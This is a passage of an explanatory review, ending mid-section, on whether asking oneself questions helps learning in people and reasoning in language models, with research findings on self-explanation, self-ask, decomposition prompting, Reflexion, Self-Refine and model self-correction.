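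A more serious problem is that the pupils who explained the passage spent an average of 2 hours 5 minutes on it, while those who read it twice spent 1 hour 6 minutes. Chi and colleagues had expected the two tasks to take about the same time. Some pupils also needed a second session, at least a week later, and people tend to remember material better when they spread their study over several days. The extra hour could account for a good part of the ten-point advantage.

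### Is it the question that helps?

Bisra's doctoral thesis, *Inducing self-explanation* (2020), combined 69 comparisons involving 5,917 learners. In each comparison, some learners received prompts or instructions to explain material to themselves and others did not. Those who received them did better by an average of 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move a learner from the middle of the group to about the 71st percentile. The table gives Bisra's averages for different kinds of study, including some listed in Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers.

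| Kind of study | Comparisons | Average advantage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the form of questions | 36 | 0.56 |
| Prompts in the form of instructions | 12 | 0.40 |
| One instruction at the start | 8 | 0.70 |
| Other learners had no extra explanation | 41 | 0.67 |
| Other learners read a ready-made explanation | 6 | 0.35 |
| Other learners used another study technique | 7 | 0.30 |
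| Self-explainers took longer | 16 | 0.72 |
| Both groups took equally long | 5 | 0.41 |

Bisra found no significant difference between any two prompt formats, including questions such as "Why does this step follow?" and instructions such as "Explain this step", though their averages differed a little. Learners who were only told at the start to explain things to themselves did at least as well as those who were repeatedly asked questions. These comparisons are between different experiments, with different texts and learners, so they can't rule out a small advantage for questions. But they make it unlikely that the benefit depends on the question form.

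Extra time is a more plausible explanation, but probably not a complete one. The advantage was larger when self-explainers spent longer on the material, though not significantly, and it was still 0.41 when both groups took the same time. That figure rests on only five studies, because most researchers didn't report how long each group took. In one experiment that Bisra describes, schoolchildren either explained mathematics problems or spent the same time practising more of them, and the two groups learned about the same amount. But Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, pooled mathematics studies and found that the immediate benefit didn't depend on whether researchers had controlled for time.

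Learners who produced their own explanations did better by 0.35 standard deviations than those given ready-made ones. This suggests that self-explanation does more than give learners extra information, since a good explanation from a teacher should do that at least as well and is less likely to be wrong. Learners may benefit from the effort, or from being able to concentrate on whatever they haven't understood. An experiment in Bisra's thesis fits the second possibility. Among 126 adults studying texts online, those given general prompts, which let them decide what needed explaining, did better on short-answer questions than those whose prompts named specific content and those who had no prompts.

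Another group of studies comes closer to self-questioning in the ordinary sense, because the students had to think of the questions themselves. Rosenshine, Meister and Chapman (1996), in *Teaching Students to Generate Questions*, reviewed experiments in which teachers trained students to ask questions about what they were reading. The students then took comprehension tests on new texts, so they couldn't gain just by remembering the practice passages. The median benefit was 0.86 standard deviations on the experimenters' own tests, but 0.36 on standardised tests. The experimenters' tests may have been more sensitive to what the training taught, or may have resembled the exercises too closely. The smaller figure is a safer guide to how much the students' reading improved in general.

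Even here, the question is hard to separate from the thinking needed to write it. To ask "Why did the harvest fail?", a pupil has to notice that the failed harvest matters to the story. Writing "The failed harvest explains why the family left" would require at least as much attention. A fair test would also need a group trained to write statements about the same points. Rosenshine and colleagues compared teaching pupils to ask questions through traditional instruction and through reciprocal teaching, in which pupils take turns leading a discussion. The results were similar, but because both methods taught questioning, we can't tell from the comparison whether pupils needed the questions.

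### Checking one's own work

There is less evidence about the checking question, "Is this right?" The closest prompts in Bisra's meta-analysis asked learners to explain their own planning or performance. Across three studies with 241 people, the average benefit was 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.07 to 0.46. Prompts to explain the meaning of a concept had a significantly larger benefit of 0.87.

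These studies measured what people had learned by the end, but a check can be useful even if it teaches nothing. Someone who rereads a tax form and corrects a wrong figure will submit a better form without knowing any more about tax. To find out whether asking "Is this right?" helps, researchers would have to count the errors people catch after asking it and the correct answers they change to wrong ones. Learning studies rarely report those numbers, which are the obvious ones to collect when a model checks its own answer.

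People also differ in what they can do with the question. A pupil who believes that blood passes through the heart's septum may answer "Is this right?" by consulting the same belief and saying yes. "How would oxygen reach the body if the two sides mixed?" is more likely to expose the mistake, because the pupil has to connect the belief to something else, and the explanation then serves as the check. Similarly, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues recommend having learners explain why common misconceptions are wrong as well as why correct information is right.

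### When self-questioning does harm

Psychologists call repeated dwelling on failures and distress rumination. It can take the form of a question, such as "Why do I always ruin things?" This question has no useful answer, although it resembles a comprehension question, and someone who keeps asking it will mostly think of more things they have ruined.

In *Types of Inner Dialogues and Functions of Self-Talk*, Oleś, Brinthaupt and colleagues (2020) surveyed 300 students in Poland and the United States about their inner conversations. One scale in the questionnaire measured ruminative dialogues, in which people blame themselves, go over failures or return to sad or annoying memories. Another measured conversations that people find unpleasant and would rather not have. The researchers found moderately strong links between the kinds of inner dialogue people have and what they use self-talk for.

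A survey like this can't show whether ruminative conversations make people feel worse or whether people have them because they already feel bad. It also doesn't single out questions. One of its items is "After failures, I blame myself in my thoughts", which people can do with statements too. Changing "Why do I always ruin things?" to "I always ruin things" would probably do little good, because the statement is no kinder. It matters more whether the person can find an answer and act on it. "What could I do differently next time?" is about the same failure, but the person can answer it and then stop.

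Self-questions can also do harm in less distressing ways, such as by disrupting a routine. In one of Lohmann and colleagues' experiments, people who saw an irrelevant question, "What should I have for dinner?", before choosing a door repeated their practised choice 49% of the time, compared with 57% when they saw nothing. During study, self-questions may lead people to neglect other parts of the material. Rittle-Johnson and Loehr (2016), in *Eliciting explanations*, point to a growing number of studies in which prompts to explain improved some aspects of learning but made others worse. For instance, a student working out why a method is valid may get less practice in carrying it out.

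### Which questions are worth asking

The case for self-questioning in people rests mainly on comprehension questions. These help most clearly when the material leaves out something that learners can work out from what they already know, such as why the pulmonary vein has no valve. A pupil who knows nothing about pressure may learn very little from asking that question.

Much of this evidence comes from undergraduates and from tests taken soon after studying. Brod (2021) warns that strategies that work for university students may not work equally well at other ages. Bisra's averages are encouraging on this point, as the benefits were 0.48 for primary school pupils, 0.43 for secondary school pupils and 0.61 for undergraduates, and did not differ significantly. It is less certain that the benefits last. In mathematics, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found only limited evidence that self-explanation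 improves learning in ordinary classrooms or that students retain what they gain.

The original finding that the motivating question "Will I?" works better than the statement "I will" has failed to replicate so often that there is no good reason to expect the effect. Checking questions may well be useful, but the learning studies don't measure the errors such questions would catch. Bisra's analysis has no separate category for decomposing questions, such as "What do I need to know first?", so its average isn't evidence that they help.

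Asking themselves some questions helps people direct their thinking, but probably not because they are phrased as questions. An instruction to explain seems to have much the same effect as "Why?", provided the person actually produces an explanation.

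## Prompting a model to ask itself sub-questions

To say who was president of the United States when physicists discovered superconductivity, you need two facts: the year of the discovery and the president that year. Researchers call each lookup a hop. Language models often answer the question for each hop correctly when asked separately but still get the combined question wrong. One early remedy was to prompt the model to write sub-questions, such as "When did physicists discover superconductivity?", and answer them one by one.

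### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

Press (2023), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, called this failure the compositionality gap and expressed it as a ratio:

compositionality gap = (questions with every sub-question right but the combined answer wrong) / (questions with every sub-question right)

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 20 chains such as Eiffel Tower → France → Paris. The model correctly answered all 20 first-hop questions and all 20 second-hop questions, but only 12 of the combined ones, a gap of 8/20, or 40%. With the combined questions worded differently, it got 14 right, a gap of 30%. When models in this experiment failed, they typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

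A model could also answer a combined question correctly without combining any facts, if it had seen the answer in its training text. Press and colleagues therefore used questions whose facts were unlikely to have appeared together. One dataset, Compositional Celebrities, asks about the birthplaces of famous people, such as the capital of the country where a certain singer was born. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) used 6,547 of its questions, which fall into 14 types. Press and colleagues also created a smaller dataset called Bamboogle.

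In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, larger models answered more questions of both kinds, but their accuracy improved faster on single facts than on combinations, so the gap did not shrink. Suppose a small model gets both facts right for 100 questions and combines them correctly in 60, while a larger model gets both right for 300 and combines them correctly in 180. The larger model answers three times as many combined questions correctly, but both have a gap of 40%. Press concluded that the larger models had memorised more facts without getting better at combining them.

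One weakness of the ratio is that a model may answer a sub-question correctly once by luck. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as known only if the model gave the right answer to several rewordings of the question. This excluded 15–44% of the cases the usual method would have counted. DeepHermes-3, which had learned by imitating reasoning traces, still failed 47% of the remaining two-fact questions, while Qwen3-8B, trained by reinforcement learning on verified answers, failed none. The two models were about equally reliable on the individual facts, so training seems to affect how well a model combines facts as well as how many it knows. These failure rates come from fewer than 20 questions per model, though, and Qwen3-8B also failed most questions that needed six or more facts.

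### The self-ask format

In self-ask, the prompt contains a few worked examples in a fixed format, followed by a new question. The model continues in the same format. For the superconductivity question, the text would look like this:

| Text | What it does |
|---|---|
| Question: Who was US president when physicists discovered superconductivity? | States the problem |
| Are follow up questions needed here: Yes. | Decides whether to split the problem |
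| Follow up: When did physicists discover superconductivity? | Asks for the linking fact |
| Intermediate answer: In 1911. | Puts that fact into the text |
| Follow up: Who was US president in 1911? | Uses the year to ask for the second fact |
| Intermediate answer: William Howard Taft. | Gives the second fact |
| So the final answer is: William Howard Taft. | Answers the original question |

The second follow-up no longer mentions superconductivity, so the model can answer it as a question about presidents. According to The Decoder's *New prompt method lets GPT-3 answer questions better*, GPT-3 got this example wrong both when answering directly and when using ordinary chain of thought, but right with self-ask.

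The fixed labels also make it easy to connect a search engine. After the model writes a follow-up question, a program can pause it, send the question to Google, paste the result after "Intermediate answer:" and let the model continue. An ordinary chain of thought doesn't mark which sentence to search for. But when a search engine answers the model's follow-up questions, the process is no longer self-questioning in the full sense.

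Most of the benefit seems to have come from writing out steps of any kind. On two-hop questions from MuSiQue, another set of multi-hop questions, a GPT-3 model gave exactly the right answer 5.6% of the time when it answered directly and 12.6% with chain of thought, according to Wizwand's *Multi-hop Question Answering on Musique 2-hop (dev)*. Self-ask raised this to 13.8%, and adding search raised it to 15.2%. Search without a language model scored only 1.5%.

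Other methods have since outperformed self-ask. *Hi-Q* (2026) compared methods for answering MuSiQue questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a later OpenAI model, and a search tool. Self-ask answered 15.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 26.8% for a system trained to split up questions and 29.3% for Hi-Q itself.

### Who asks, when and how often

Other methods also have the model write sub-questions, but differ in when it writes them or how many it writes. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2023) has the model plan all the parts first. *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (Dua, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) has it ask and answer in separate runs. *SQuARE* (Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues, 2025) has it write a fixed number of questions for every problem.

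| Method | Who writes the sub-questions | When | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ask | The model | One at a time, within one continuous text | As many as the model thinks necessary |
| Least-to-most | The model | All of them before it solves any | Depends on the problem |
| Successive prompting | The model | One at a time, each in a separate run | Until the model writes that none are left |
| SQuARE | The model | Before it answers the original question | Set in the prompt, normally three |

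The name "least-to-most" comes from educational psychology, where it describes a series of prompts that help a student learn a new skill. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model a single worked example about finding how many apples Elsa and Anna have together when Elsa has five and Anna has two more than Elsa. The least-to-most version listed two questions before the solution, "How many apples does Anna have?" and "How many apples do they have together?" The chain-of-thought version gave the same solution without the questions.

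On school maths problems, the version with questions scored 62.4% and the version without them 60.9%. The questions helped most on problems needing at least five steps (45.2% against 39.1%) and slightly hurt performance on two-step problems (74.5% against 76.7%). The model could solve almost every problem it had failed when the researchers wrote the sub-questions by hand, so choosing the right questions was a large part of the difficulty. Examples that taught the model to split up maths problems didn't teach it to split up questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

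Successive prompting lets developers handle each step differently. In one of Dua and colleagues' examples, the model must say who kicked the longest field goal in the first half of a football game. It asks for all the field goals in that half, then for the largest distance, and finally for the player who kicked the field goal from that distance. Developers can give the second question to a calculator. With GPT-J, a small open model, chain of thought had an F1 score of 27.6 on a set of such questions, compared with 29.9 for successive prompting and 31.9 for successive prompting with a calculator. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

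SQuARE prompts the model to write and briefly answer three questions based on the original one, then give a final answer. Fleischer and colleagues tested it on three sets of questions, with Wikipedia passages supplied. They compared it with chain of thought and with a prompt that makes the model rephrase the question before answering.

| Questions | Model | Passages only | Chain of thought | Rephrasing | SQuARE |
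|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3B | 82.0 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 8B | 89.5 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 92.5 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 92.7 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3B | 26.0 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 31.5 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 8B | 26.5 | 31.0 | 28.5 | 33.5 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 45.3 | 46.7 | 47.3 | 46.7 |
| ASQA | Llama 3B | 21.5 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 26.6 |
| ASQA | Llama 8B | 23.1 | 24.8 | 25.5 | 28.8 |
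| ASQA | GPT-4o | 30.4 | 31.9 | 30.1 | 31.7 |

SQuARE came first on every question set for the two small Llama models, but on only one of three for GPT-4o. Each set had only 200 questions, so SQuARE's 2.5-point lead over chain of thought on HotpotQA with the Llama 8B model amounts to five questions.

Having the model write more questions didn't reliably help. With three, five and ten questions, the Llama 8B model scored 92.5, 94.0 and 94.0 on TriviaQA, 33.5, 31.5 and 33.5 on HotpotQA, and 28.8, 27.9 and 27.8 on ASQA. Fleischer and colleagues suggest that extra questions can add redundancy or noise. Results got worse in nearly every case when the model summarised what it had learned or took a vote among its answers.

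SQuARE's questions don't always split up the problem, either. In the paper's main example, the model has to give the nationality of the anthropologists Alfred Gell and Edmund Leach. The model's first sub-question is about the main areas of study of Gell, "a British social anthropologist", so it already contains the answer. If such questions help, they probably do so by bringing related facts into the text.

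### More steps or easier recall?

There are two main explanations for why sub-questions help. One is that they allow more serial computation, because the model can use each written answer in its next run. In a single run, finding the year 1911 may take up most of the model's layers and leave too few to look up who was in office. The other is that a model recalls a fact more easily when the question is about that fact alone, or when the text includes related facts.

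*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises studies of model internals, which found that models often retrieve the linking fact but don't use it in later layers. This is what you would expect if models retrieve the fact too late. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models get better at the first hop but hardly at the second.

The best evidence for the serial explanation comes from comparing questions that need the same kinds of facts but differ in whether one step depends on another. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a post from January 2026, asked models to answer without writing any steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when it had to add two facts, such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died and the number of crusades. It got only 7.3% right when it had to name the chemical element whose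 atomic number was the sum of two facts. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The models could evidently recall two facts at once, but struggled to use their sum to look up a third.

The evidence for easier recall comes mostly from single-hop questions, where there is nothing to decompose. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and found that reasoning helped them recall single facts too. They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

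So some of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of the words. Fixed filler gives the model more room to compute in parallel. This differs from the serial explanation, because filler's words are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. On one set of questions, filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and became less useful beyond that.

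Gekhman and colleagues also extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list. The list helped more than filler of similar length, even with reasoning off. For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately, and with filler it named the seventh. With a list of the other kings, it got the tenth right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses a different method and similarly argues that thinking mainly helps a model recall answers it has already stored, rather than derive them from other facts. Derivation could help even if the model had never stored the answer.

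*ImplicitHop* (2026) gives some idea of how much recall matters in multi-hop questions. With reasoning off, three large models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) combined up to three facts at least 94% of the time when the prompt contained them. When the models had to recall the facts, they combined two only 37–64% of the time, although they knew each fact. But supplying the facts isn't always enough. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B failed 89% of combined questions about invented families, places and numbers, even though the prompt contained the facts and the model had answered each sub-question correctly.

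Both explanations therefore have good support, and self-ask could help in both ways. But wrong intermediate answers also become part of the input, so self-ask could do harm too. Gekhman and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, 41.4% of reasoning traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces containing a false fact. Some of that difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when they compared traces for the same question.

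### Does it have to be a question?

Neither explanation requires a question. The statement "I need the year of the discovery, which was 1911" would put the same fact into the text as a follow-up question and its answer would. The list of Nepalese kings contained no questions.

Least-to-most prompting also had its most impressive results on tasks where the model split up the problem without asking questions. In one, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list, and it first split the list into "think", "think, machine", "think, machine, learning" and so on. On lists of 12 words it got 74.0% right, compared with 31.8% for chain of thought, or 38.4% for chain of thought with more examples. In another, the model translated commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, and got 99.7% right, compared with 16.2% for chain of thought.

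The apple experiment comes closest to testing the effect of the questions themselves, which added only 1.5 points. Even that gain may not be due to their being phrased as questions, because the list also gave the model a plan. Dua and colleagues contrast their question-and-answer pairs with the declarative sentences of chain of thought, but their method also showed the model fresh examples at every step. None of these experiments compares a question such as "How many apples does Anna have?" with an instruction such as "First work out how many apples Anna has". As with self-explanation in people, the evidence suggests that the work a question prompts matters more than the question form.

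### Current models

A model's no-CoT ability is how hard a problem it can solve without writing any intermediate steps. This has improved a great deal since GPT-3. In the January 2026 tests, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly without written steps. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% when the researcher added filler (the numbers from 1 to 300) and 46% without it. It also answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly, but no model did much better than chance on four hops. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off, so the researcher had to suppress it indirectly, and the model may still have done some hidden reasoning. More recently, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much better at such questions than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

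The improvement is uneven. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the link was a country, but only 5% when it was a year, as in the superconductivity example. So the compositionality gap still exists when models have to answer immediately, but it matters less in ordinary use, because they can write out the steps. In Yu and colleagues' small models, chain of thought cut failures to between a fifth and a third of their previous level.

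In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether sub-questions still help, using nine models and 1,433 multi-hop questions. They supplied correct sub-questions, so a bad plan couldn't explain a failure. The models answered them either all in one response or one at a time in separate runs. For four of the models, the table shows accuracy with direct prompting and the change in percentage points with sub-questions.

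| Model | Bamboogle, direct | All at once | One at a time | MuSiQue, direct | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.7% | +26.8 | +29.3 | 23.0% | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.5% | +26.8 | +22.8 | 24.5% | +9.6 | +6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | +1.6 | +1.5 | 47.5% | +5.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6% | +3.2 | +2.4 | 53.9% | +0.4 | −7.8 |

On Bamboogle, the sub-questions helped the two open models a lot but made little difference to Gemini and GPT-5.1. A likely reason is that these last two models already reason before they answer, even when the prompt is direct. High scores also leave less room for improvement, but that can't fully explain the result, since GPT-5.1 got almost half of the MuSiQue questions wrong and still gained almost nothing. Answering one sub-question at a time may have hurt GPT-5.1 because each run included only the current sub-question,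 without the original problem or the earlier steps.

Madhwal and colleagues also found that sub-questions can help detect errors. If a model's direct answer differs from the one it reaches through sub-questions, the direct answer is more likely to be wrong, so the model can output "I don't know" instead. Comparing the two answers detected errors better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty.

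Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared five prompts related to self-ask, though not self-ask itself, on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. In eight models that weren't otherwise asked to reason, "Let me think step by step" raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and an instruction to gather information and devise a plan raised it by 4.6. The other three prompts did about as well. In four models that already reasoned, none of the five prompts changed accuracy by more than about half a point. In the two models where they could measure the effect of switching on built-in reasoning, it added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

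Prompts can still help reasoning models a little with recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step improved its recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions. The same instruction made three models slightly worse at maths problems. Reasoning models are usually trained a lot on maths, so they may already write the steps they need for those problems but make less use of the facts they could recall.

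In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) made models ask questions partway through a maths solution. A second copy of the same model answered, and the first then rewrote the step it had been working on. For three Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, accuracy on competition problems fell by about one point on one set and rose by one to four points on another, all within the margin of error. Olmo-3-7B, from a different developer, improved from 91.2% to 97.0% on the first set. Overall, the questions were as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to make a wrong one correct.

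The questions were nevertheless informative. Luo and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the model's internal state just before and just after it wrote a question. The predictor could estimate fairly well whether the solution would be correct, even before anyone had answered the question. The model's internal state contained signs that the solution might be wrong, but the model often failed to use them to correct its work.

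## Models that check and revise their own answers

A model checking its own answer can sometimes use outside information, such as an error message from running its program or feedback from someone who has the correct answer. Otherwise it has only its own text and what it learned in training, which also produced any mistakes in the answer. Early results on self-correction seemed to conflict partly because researchers compared these two situations as if they were the same.

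### Reflexion: notes after a failure

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, let a model try the same task several times and write a note to itself after each failure. Each attempt follows the same steps:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. Depending on the task, it may compare the answer with the correct one, apply a simple rule or run a set of tests.
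3. If the attempt failed, the model reads the record of it and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The program stores this reflection, usually keeping no more than the last three, and puts it in the prompt for the next attempt.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the tries run out. The model doesn't change, so anything it learns is in the notes.

One task in a simulated house was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first try, the model picked up the mug from one desk, went to another to find a lamp, and failed. It then wrote a reflection noting that the first desk had a lamp, and on its second try it succeeded in three actions. With Reflexion, the model completed 130 of 134 such tasks over 12 rounds, 22 percentage points better than when it started again after each failure without reflecting.

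On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, the evaluator checked each answer against the correct one and gave the model the result. Retrying without reflection corrected none of the model's initial wrong answers. With reflection, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80% when it was given the relevant passages. Accuracy was also 8 points higher with reflection notes than when the model was shown only its last attempt.

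For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and a computer ran them. GPT-4's score on one set of Python problems rose from 80.1% to 91.0%, but on another it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The model stopped revising a program once it passed the tests, and the tests were much less reliable on the second set, where 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on the first.

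Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the reflections separately, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust.

| Tests | Written reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Eight points is only four problems, so these differences could be due to chance. But the explanation is plausible: without tests, the model couldn't tell whether its program worked, so it kept editing programs that were already correct.

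### Self-Refine: feedback from the same model

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used no outside evaluator. One model, M, writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, with a different prompt for each job:

y₀ = M(p_draft, x)

fbₜ = M(p_feedback, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_rewrite, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

Here x is the task, yₜ is the draft after t rewrites and fbₜ is the feedback on it. The model uses all the earlier drafts and feedback in each rewrite, so it can avoid repeating a mistake. The process stops after four rounds, or sooner if the model judges in its feedback that the draft is good enough. In one example, the model wrote a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to N. In its feedback, it called the loop slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it then used.

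| Task for GPT-4 | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20–30 required words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Solving maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The largest gain was in conversation, where GPT-4 judged which version was better. Its judgments agreed fairly well with people's. Scores also depended on the type of feedback. When ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of reviews, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

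The exception was maths, where ChatGPT's accuracy rose by just 0.2 points. Its feedback on 94% of its solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain exceeded five points. The model could evidently fix some of its mistakes but usually failed to detect them.

### Reviewing without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this weakness. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, a program with the correct answers ended the process as soon as the model was right, while in the other the model had no such help.

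| Model and questions | First answer | Two reviews, no help | Reviews that stop at a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-2, school maths | 62.0% | 36.5% | Not tested |
| Llama-2, common sense | 64.0% | 36.5% | Not tested |

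The gains in the last column are less impressive than they look. The common-sense questions have five options, so picking a different one at random after each wrong answer, up to twice, would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%. Stopping at a correct answer also prevents the model from changing it, which was the main danger. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed one, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one.

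Suppose that a model gets a share *a* of its first answers right, and that a review fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and breaks a share *b* of the right ones. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ab

If 90% of first answers are right and the review makes 1% of those wrong, accuracy drops by 0.9 points, and the review has to fix 9% of the wrong answers to make up for that. An accurate model therefore needs a check that is very good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues' default prompt asked the model to report any serious problems, which may have encouraged it to find some. Asking it to verify the answer and explain lowered GPT-4-Turbo's maths accuracy less, from 91.5% to 91.0%, but no prompt they tried improved accuracy.

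A fair test also has to allow for the extra computation. Huang and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT criticise each other's maths solutions. This took nine responses per problem and raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0%, but generating nine answers and taking the most common one reached 88.2%. They also found that some of Self-Refine's benefit came from a poor initial prompt. For the task with required words, Madaan and colleagues had reported that revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues gave clearer instructions at the start, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

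### What reinforcement learning changed

The models in these experiments had no special training in when to revise an answer. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers provides some of this training, because it favours habits that raise the success rate. Revisions should then fix errors more often and spoil correct answers less often, and the trained model no longer needs to be given the correct answer.

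*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on a hard school maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, occurred occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek describes this as the model learning a particular form of reflection. But the company also doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped. Some of the extra "waits" may be due to longer responses, and the word list includes "but" and "however", which often don't indicate checking.

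Models showed some of these habits before they were trained to reason at length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero did so more often, but answers with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' chains of thought and found that even models without training in long reasoning often corrected them. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' results. A model may notice a planted error more easily than one of its own, because it would have been unlikely to write the planted one.

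Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied why the same training helps some models much more than others. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which you combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, you can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, began with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama 30%. Gandhi and colleagues attributed the difference to four behaviours, which Qwen already showed much more often than Llama before training.

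| Behaviour | What the model does | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks a result against what the problem requires | "Let's verify this result by..." |
| Backtracking | Gives up an approach that is failing | "This approach won't work because..." |
| Subgoal setting | Splits the problem into manageable steps | "To solve this, we first need to..." |
| Backward chaining | Works back from the desired result | "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..." |

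Verification does the job of a checking question, and subgoal setting that of a decomposing question, although the typical wordings are all statements.

To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a few examples that contained them. Llama then learned about as well as Qwen. Placeholder text of the same length left Llama at roughly 30–35%, so longer responses alone weren't enough. Examples that showed the behaviours but reached wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, so Llama was learning the behaviours rather than the solutions.

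When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking while the other two faded. This result probably depends on the puzzle. Trying combinations and checking them is a good strategy in Countdown because a working combination is hard to find but very easy to check against the target, whereas essays and business plans have no such test.

Later in training, Qwen mostly stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried combinations until one reached the target. It must still have been recognising the right result, so a model can keep checking after it stops writing the checks out.

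### Confirming an answer or changing it

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models change their answers. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight models and used another model to find every point where a solution stated a possible final answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

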